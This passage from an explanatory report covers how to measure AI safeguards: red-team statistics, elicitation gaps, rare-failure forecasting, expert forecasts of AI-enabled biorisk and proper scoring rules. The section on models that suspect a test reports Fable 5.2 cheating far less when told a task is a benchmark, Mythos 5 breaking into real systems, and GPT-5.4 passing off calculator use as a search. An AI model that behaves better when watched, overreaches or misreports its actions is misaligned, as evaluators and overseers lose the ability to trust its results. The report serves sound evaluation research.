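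Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

Developers could help readers weigh their results by publishing the number of failures, the number of trials and the upper limit on the failure rate. A developer with no failures in 520 prompts would report a limit of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Kaur looked at nine developers' documents and found only one measured harm rate published with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

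### Tests that separate strong defenses from weak ones

Skilled red teams can get much more evidence from far fewer trials, provided they break weak defenses more often than strong ones. In Kaur's invented example, a team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. If it fails to break a new safeguard, the likelihood ratio for weak versus strong is 10% to 90%, or 1/9, so someone who had given even odds should now put the chance that the safeguard is weak at 10%. A passive test, with failure rates of 0.1% per prompt for weak safeguards and 0.05% for strong ones, would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

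A second team also breaks 90% of weak safeguards, but it breaks 85% of strong ones. If this team fails to break a safeguard, the ratio is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, and the chance that the safeguard is weak falls only from 50% to 40%. Even five separate failures by the second team are together weaker evidence than one failure by the first. The second team's successes are weaker evidence still, because it breaks nearly everything.

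Both teams could advertise a 90% success rate against weak safeguards, so a bank hiring a red team should also ask how often the team gets past defenses that are known to be good. The team could measure both rates by attacking one system with deliberate holes and another that has held up well elsewhere. AI models that have held up well are hard to find. AISI's experts have broken every system they tested for jailbreaks, so nobody knows how often they would fail against a good enough safeguard.

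When an expert sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A developer that counted it as 100 trials would greatly overstate its evidence. A second trial would require starting again with a different expert who knew nothing of the first attempt.

### Testers who try less hard than attackers

Capability elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show the worst it can do. They might write better prompts, give the model software tools, retrain it or try more often. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's measurement of its model's capabilities as a lower bound, because someone with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the model. The difference between what the developer measured and what someone else could get is called the elicitation gap.

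A test can greatly understate what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that on some tasks for AI agents, changing the elicitation, or the methods used to draw out a model's abilities, made much more difference than changing the model version. Automated tests can also stop for reasons that would not stop an attacker. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of a website. A criminal could solve the puzzle by hand and let the agent carry on.

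Simply repeating the same requests can change a test's result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

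An automated judge classified those answers, and it may have flagged some harmless ones by mistake. If it flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one false alarm after 10,000 tries. The result for Olmo suggests the judge was more accurate than that. If it was equally accurate for every model, false alarms could account for at most 17.9% of requests, too few to explain most of Llama's failures.

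The models' ranking also changed with effort. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did after a few tries, but to more requests after 1,000 tries. A company that chose Llama because of a short test would have picked the weaker model against a patient attacker. Because a result at one level of effort may not hold at another, a developer should state how long its testers had, what access and tools they used, and how many times they tried each request.

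Testers sometimes have advantages that attackers lack, such as the privileged access that OpenAI gave AISI. Because of these advantages, a failed test may overstate the danger from ordinary criminals, and a clean result would be more convincing.

Studies of whether AI helps people do harm, called "uplift" studies, can also return a kind of clean result. Some participants work on a task with a model and others work without it. Suppose 10% of people can do the task alone and 30% can do it with the model. A study with 20 people in each group would miss this tripling more than half the time, and the researchers might then report "no significant difference". Detecting it 95% of the time would take about 100 people per group.

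*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that 95% standard because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. It also recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers first decide how large an effect would be worrying and then check whether the data rule out one that large. Since a model may help skilled or practiced users more than novices, the paper recommends that studies vary participants' training, tools and time with the model.

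### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model more thoroughly may not help if it behaves differently during a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioral tests can show that a model has an ability, but can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. A model that recognizes every cue its testers rely on could act exactly like a model without the ability.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether someone is monitoring them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable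 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but a developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would underestimate its rate of cheating without the line about fivefold.

Knowing that a model suspects it is being tested is not enough to correct the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked such suspicion to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A model that thinks it is being graded may behave better than usual, which makes a clean result too reassuring. But a model that thinks its targets are simulated may be more reckless, as Mythos 5 seems to have been when it broke into real systems during Anthropic's exercises.

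More realistic tests may be harder for models to recognize. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked whether conversations came from tests or real use, it labeled nearly all the traditional tests correctly. When OpenAI replayed real conversations with a new model's answers, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations.

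### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three and Kaur's formulas assume that the trials are independent. Test sets often contain many variations on the same request, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of variations and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result rises from about 0.6% to about 2%.

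When trials are correlated, clean results become more common, but so do results with many failures at once, so the measured failure rate isn't too low on average. But reading a clean result as if the trials were independent is a form of overprecision, and it makes the defense look safer than the evidence allows.

In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic wrote that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. So readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a bad response, but not the share of responses that are bad, which is closer to what users experience.

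The calculations also assume that the test inputs resemble those in real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests from users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This mismatch can bias results in either direction. Test prompts are much more dangerous than ordinary requests, so the failure rate on them will usually exceed the rate across all users. But if the test prompts are all in plain English and attackers write in code or another language, a clean result may provide no information about those attacks. Kaur's comparison can't establish how serious the problem is, because the real requests came from ordinary users, and no large public collection of real attacks exists.

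Attackers are also unlikely to keep using the methods in the test. Suppose 1,000 people each try one attack with a 0.1% chance of success. If they work separately, one will succeed on average. But if the first to succeed posts the method online, everyone who has not yet tried can copy it, and hundreds may succeed. A test with a fixed list of attacks will therefore usually make a defense look too strong. A developer that notices the attack in time can reduce the number of successes by blocking the method.

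A test result can also look clean because the judge missed successful attacks. If a judge misses them at random as often as FAR.AI's did (23.6% of the time), the upper limit on the attack success rate after 300 apparently clean trials is 1.3% instead of 1%.

### From small tests to deployment

A popular model may answer billions of requests a day, and no developer can test that many in advance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. Their method uses the chance that a given prompt will produce a harmful answer, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. An ordinary test discards this information. A model might refuse two prompts when asked each once, but over many repeats, one might produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a million.

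They estimate the probability for every prompt in the test and study how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each one. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a larger set.

Suppose the worst prompt in a typical set of 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have about a 5% chance and the worst in 100,000 about a 13% chance. A developer that tested each of its 1,000 prompts once might have seen no harmful answers.

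Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimating a risk is safer than underestimating it, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin of error.

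The largest sets in these experiments had 500,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions but could not check that. They also assumed that the test prompts came from the same source as later prompts and that attackers would not adapt. In most of the experiments, they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

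Angell and colleagues dealt with that last problem by estimating the chance of any harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those answers is 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The original's rate is then 20% ÷ 1,000, or 0.02%. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct testing with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

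Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could greatly change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 28%. Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the change somewhat, through the optimizer's curse, but this is very unlikely to account for a two-million-fold difference. A developer that tests only one wording of each request could badly underestimate the risk.

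Another approach reaches rare failures in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. In a simplified version, a tester keeps the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, generates similar prompts with answers at least as long, and keeps the top 10% again. If 20% of the prompts pass the danger threshold after three rounds, the overall probability of passing it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. The method needed as few as 200 tests and no access to a model's internals. But the prompts came from an artificial source, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. An ordinary search for failures doesn't provide even this kind of estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that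 finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of model misbehavior with the rates measured after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior. They finalized the predictions before looking at the measured rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release. Across GPT-5.4 and earlier models, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

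The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how software tools responded. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

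The forecasts were also no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about those changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will change that much.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that threshold could happen nearly 5,000 times a day. So OpenAI still uses red teams and targeted tests to look for rare but severe failures.

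## Expert forecasts of AI threats and safeguards

No test of a model can measure the chance that someone will use AI to cause an epidemic, so developers and governments ask experts to estimate that chance and how much safeguards would reduce it. In two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which researches how well people predict events, experts made errors in opposite directions.

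### Epidemic risk and a virology test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028. The experts then gave new estimates that assumed AI had reached various abilities by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

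Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to METR (2026), o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because an expert who sees a model pass the test five years early may conclude that passing means less than it seemed to. After o3 passed, FRI asked a different group about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. The groups and questions differed somewhat, but there is no sign that forecasters had raised their estimates fivefold.

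### The forecast for a bundle of safeguards

The experts also imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk was then 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if a bundle of measures was in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the bundle:

- the most advanced models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download their weights;
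- developers would add safeguards against jailbreaks;
- major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

Together, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. The 0.4% forecast is for all of them combined. If screening orders accounted for most of the reduction, a developer that cited the figure as support for its own filters would be overrating them.

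This forecast has not been tested against real outcomes. Nobody has shown that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, and the bundle of safeguards is not in force. Anyone can still download open-weight models, and the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, recommends making order screening mandatory, which implies that it is not mandatory yet.

Even after 2028, the record will provide little evidence for choosing between annual epidemic risks of 1.25% and 0.4%. An epidemic would occur about once in 80 years at the higher rate and once in 250 years at the lower, so a single year without one is almost equally likely under both. By the previous section's formula, reaching a likelihood ratio of 0.1 would take about 270 consecutive years without an epidemic.

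The only evidence so far is indirect. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. This is a reason to doubt the 0.4% forecast if the forecasters assumed that safeguards would prevent jailbreaks. The finding matters less if they assumed only that jailbreaks would become slower and harder to find.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Forecasts about laboratory skills are much easier to check. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for a randomized trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

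Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a relatively safe virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

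| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Luck is very unlikely to explain the forecasting error for the AI group. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 people would have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been about 0.4%. The forecast for the internet group may have been close to right, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

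The trial measured the effect of AI much less precisely. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI may have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. But the data rule out the 15-point gain that the median forecasts implied, since the interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 points.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also combined all five of the trial's tasks in an analysis they had not planned, which gave a ratio of 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

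Like the forecasters, the researchers had overestimated how many people would succeed. When they decided how many people to recruit, they assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. A finding of little effect suits such companies. But the team had registered its main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

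### Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists

Superforecasters' predictions came closest to the trial's success rates and virologists' were furthest away, but there is limited evidence that the groups differ in skill. For the AI group, the virologists' median forecast was 40%, compared with 20% for everyone else (p = 0.065). The superforecasters' median was 16%, compared with 40% for the two expert groups combined (p = 0.24). Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample at random many times, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the redraws.

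The list of the most accurate individuals is somewhat stronger evidence. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If a person's group had nothing to do with accuracy, the chance that all 17 virologists would miss the top 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the cutoff was arbitrary, and all the answers came from one trial. A trial in which novices did surprisingly well would have favored the virologists.

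The virologists also expected the smallest effect from AI. Their medians imply that it would raise the success rate by a third, which is closer to the combined estimate of 1.4 times than the superforecasters' doubling is. Their main error was overestimating beginners, perhaps because the tasks are routine for them. An organization should therefore ask experts separately how often attackers succeed now and how much AI would add, since an expert may be wrong about one and right about the other.

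Learning the result changed the forecasters' views of epidemic risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so this agreement doesn't show that they had become more accurate.

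They also predicted the results of a repeat trial. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. That is slow progress, and participants in the first study had already underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the virology test. A repeat with current models would show whether forecasters have now overcorrected.

### Test scores and practical help

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. In the first study, they expected a model to take longer to do well on a written test than it did, and in the second they overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. Different people took part in the two studies, so the results don't show that any one expert made both errors.

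Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is to novices. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

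The error may also have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments generally.

The trial may have understated what AI can do for a determined attacker. METR's account, by one of the trial's authors, notes that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

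The gap between knowledge and practice may be smaller in hacking, where an AI agent can carry out the steps itself. AISI made the opposite error in this area when it expected its hardest simulated network to withstand attack for much longer than it did.

A developer needs both kinds of forecast. If it plans its safeguards around the date when experts expect a model to pass a test, they may come years too late. If it treats a passed test as proof that novices can now do the work, it may block useful biology research for little benefit. METR recommends building safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them, partly because developers need time to reduce the number of harmless questions the safeguards block.

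### Estimates, discussion and revision

FRI's studies use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts. (It is unrelated to the capability elicitation discussed in the previous section.) *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

Each expert first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value for each quantity, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The analysts ask in this order to reduce overconfidence. The experts then meet to compare their reasons, and afterward each gives a second estimate in private. The analysts combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

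Suppose a bank asks two experts, Novak and Lee, to estimate the chance that its mail filter will stop at least 80% of AI-written phishing emails. Working alone, Novak says 30% and Lee says 95%. When they discuss their estimates, Novak points out that the seller tested the filter only on older, human-written emails. Lee had not known this and lowers his estimate to 80%, while Novak stays at 30%. Their average falls from 62.5% to 55%.

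The private first round matters because Novak might have kept quiet if Lee, a well-known expert, had spoken first. The discussion gave Lee a fact he lacked, but it would not have corrected an error both experts shared.

### Cooke's method

Giving Novak's and Lee's forecasts equal weight treats the two as equally reliable. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. For its seed questions, the bank might ask what share of phishing emails similar filters stopped at each of 20 other banks.

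For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. The analysts then count how many true answers fell below, between and above these figures.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected, out of 20 | Novak | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
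| Below the low figure | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the low and middle figures | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the middle and high figures | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Lee's ranges missed seven answers, while a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about two. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert's results would differ from the expected counts by at least as much as the scored expert's did. Novak scored 0.83 and Lee scored 0.026.

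A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Suppose Lee scores 1.6 for information and Novak 0.8. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.66 for Novak and 0.04 for Lee, so Novak gets 94% of the weight and Lee 6%. The combined chance that the filter will stop at least 80% of the emails is then 0.94 × 30% + 0.06 × 80%, or about 33%, compared with 55% if both experts had equal weight. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score, and Lee would get no weight if that minimum were 0.05.

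Experts in real studies often look like Lee. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, only about 16 would have scored that low. In the same studies, analysts set performance weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result so one-sided that it would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. However, people who use Cooke's method produced nearly all of this evidence.

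Some specialists in expert judgment consider the method, formally called the Classical Model, inappropriate, as Hanea and Nane (2021) acknowledge in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. They also report that equal weights often do well for a single best estimate, while performance weights do better for an accurate range. A bank needs the range to estimate how bad a month could get.

The main weakness is the assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real one. Hanea and Nane recommend asking both in the same format, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. They add that researchers don't yet know how well experts can apply their knowledge to neighboring subjects. Novak may be excellent at judging how well filters stop ordinary phishing but have no special insight into emails written by AI.

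### Panels in AI risk modeling

Researchers have begun to use expert panels to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA procedure to collect expert estimates about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 security experts they invited took part. The experts estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, assuming that AI could complete hacking tasks of increasing difficulty.

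Because the researchers had no true answers to compare the estimates with, they checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who know they hold an unusual view perhaps should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check measures whether experts allow for disagreement, but Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could be far from the truth. They gave each expert equal weight and advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

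A panel like this takes weeks or months, so the team also had a language model play five security experts. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so in some cases the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, but a company that used only the simulated panel would plan for a much smaller threat. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) propose testing simulated panels on related questions with known answers, which is similar to Cooke's approach.

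Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that validation remains an open problem for the field. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available on catastrophic risks, but argues that analysts can describe uncertainty without asking experts for a probability.

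Seed questions are harder to find in biology than in computer security. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that security experts can draw on decades of incident data, while there have been practically no sophisticated modern biological attacks to learn from. Laboratory trials could fill part of the gap. The 15 people who best predicted Active Site's results had put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Favoring their estimate would be a crude form of performance weighting, and it assumes that people who can predict how novices do in a laboratory can also predict epidemics.

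Computer security analysts could use Cooke's method now. A panel on ransomware could also predict 20 figures from an industry breach report due a month later. Once the report came out, the analysts could weight each expert's other estimates by how well that expert had predicted the report's figures.

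## Scoring rules and training as corrections

To find out how much it overrates its defenses, an organization can record forecasts, run tests and score the forecasts against the results. This works only if people can't improve their expected scores by stating probabilities they don't believe.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose a bank's security manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a red team will reach the payment system. The bank counts a break-in as 1 and no break-in as 0, and penalizes her by the distance between her forecast and the outcome. If she says 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. If she says 0%, it is 0.30, so the bank has given her a reason to report no risk.

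The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, removes that reason by squaring the distance:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The manager's expected score is now 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.30 if she says 0%.

The same is true of any other belief. If the true chance is q, the expected Brier score is:

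q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast does not affect the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. The best forecast is therefore the true chance, or the forecaster's best estimate of it. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives (p − q)² as the expected penalty for stating p when the true chance is q.

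The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the manager says 30%, she gets a penalty of 1.20 if the red team breaks in and 0.36 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

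As p increases, the penalty changes at a rate of (p − q) ÷ [p(1 − p)]. The rate is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the penalty is lowest when p equals q.

The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. A Brier score cannot exceed 1. Under the log score, someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance gets a penalty of 6.9 if it happens, and someone who gives it no chance gets an infinite penalty.

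### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer forecasts, for each of its next ten releases, a 2% chance that outside testers will break it within 40 hours. The testers break six. The developer scores 0.98² for each of those six and 0.02² for each of the other four, so its mean Brier score is 0.576. Its mean log penalty is 2.36. The table compares these scores with those other forecasts would have earned on the same releases.

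| Forecast | Mean Brier score | Mean log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every release | 0.576 | 2.36 |
| 90% for every release | 0.330 | 0.98 |
| 50% for every release | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 60% for every release | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| 80% for five releases (four broken), 40% for five (two broken) | 0.200 | 0.59 |

Nobody could have known in advance that 60% would be the best constant forecast. The 90% forecast is fairer to compare with the developer's, since it is roughly what someone would have predicted from the record of expert attacks on safeguards. It was much too high for these ten releases but still scored far better than 2%.

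A bad score can come from poor judgment or from hard questions. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, use a formula that separates the two:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

Calibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. For the developer it is (0.02 − 0.60)², or 0.336. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. It is zero here because the developer gave every release the same forecast. Variability depends only on the events, and is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Miscalibration therefore accounts for 58% of the total of 0.576.

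The last row of the table shows the value of resolution. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, like the constant 60%, but they also distinguish stronger releases from weaker ones, which lowers the score by 0.04.

Bad luck can't explain the developer's result unless the releases shared a flaw. If the true risk were 2% per release, the chance of six or more breaks in ten releases would be about 1 in 80 million.

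### Rare events

Brier scores are much less useful for the failures that matter most. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophic failure is 1% a year and the developer says 0.1%. The developer has understated the risk tenfold, but this raises its expected Brier score by only (0.001 − 0.01)², or about 0.00008. The correct forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, so the error makes the score less than 1% worse.

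The expected log penalty rises by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070. The increase of 0.014 is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)], which *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) identifies as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true risk. If the true risk is 1%, a developer that denies any risk can expect a better score than one that says 2.1%. Jewson (2018) notes in *The problem with the Brier score* that for an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% beats a forecast of 25% on average, although the 0% forecast is completely wrong one time in ten. Jewson concludes that forecasters should stop using the Brier score.

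That goes too far as a general rule, because an honest forecast of 10% beats both of those forecasts under either score. The scores differ only in which wrong forecast they penalize more. Serafini and colleagues suggest choosing a score by purpose, and think the log score may suit warnings where overconfidence could lead to deaths. A developer's forecasts of catastrophic misuse are similar. But under the log score, one surprise can outweigh years of good forecasts.

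Neither score can make up for a lack of events. In a year without a catastrophe, a developer that forecasts a 0.1% chance of one gets a log penalty of 0.001, while a developer that correctly forecasts 1% gets 0.010. The overconfident developer therefore has the better score until a catastrophe happens, and there is a 90% chance that none will happen in ten years. A single catastrophe would add 2.3 more to the overconfident developer's penalty than to the other's, enough to erase a lead built up over about 250 years without one.

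Earthquake researchers have the same difficulty even with thousands of forecasts. Serafini and colleagues considered a map divided into 10,000 cells. One model gave each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and another gave a third of that. They found that the data would clearly favor the first model only if more than 12 cells had an earthquake. If the first model were exactly right, ten cells would have one on average, and more than 12 would have one only about a fifth of the time.

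Some questions also take decades to settle. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts of changes in national borders and in which countries have nuclear weapons. Researchers asked the questions in 1988 and 1997, and nobody could fully score the answers until 2022.

According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), the most popular score for forecasts of the size of a loss has a related weakness, which is that it can't distinguish between forecasts that treat extreme outcomes differently. A bank could be right about its fraud losses in ordinary years and badly wrong about the worst year in a century, with little effect on its score.

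### Scoring more frequent events

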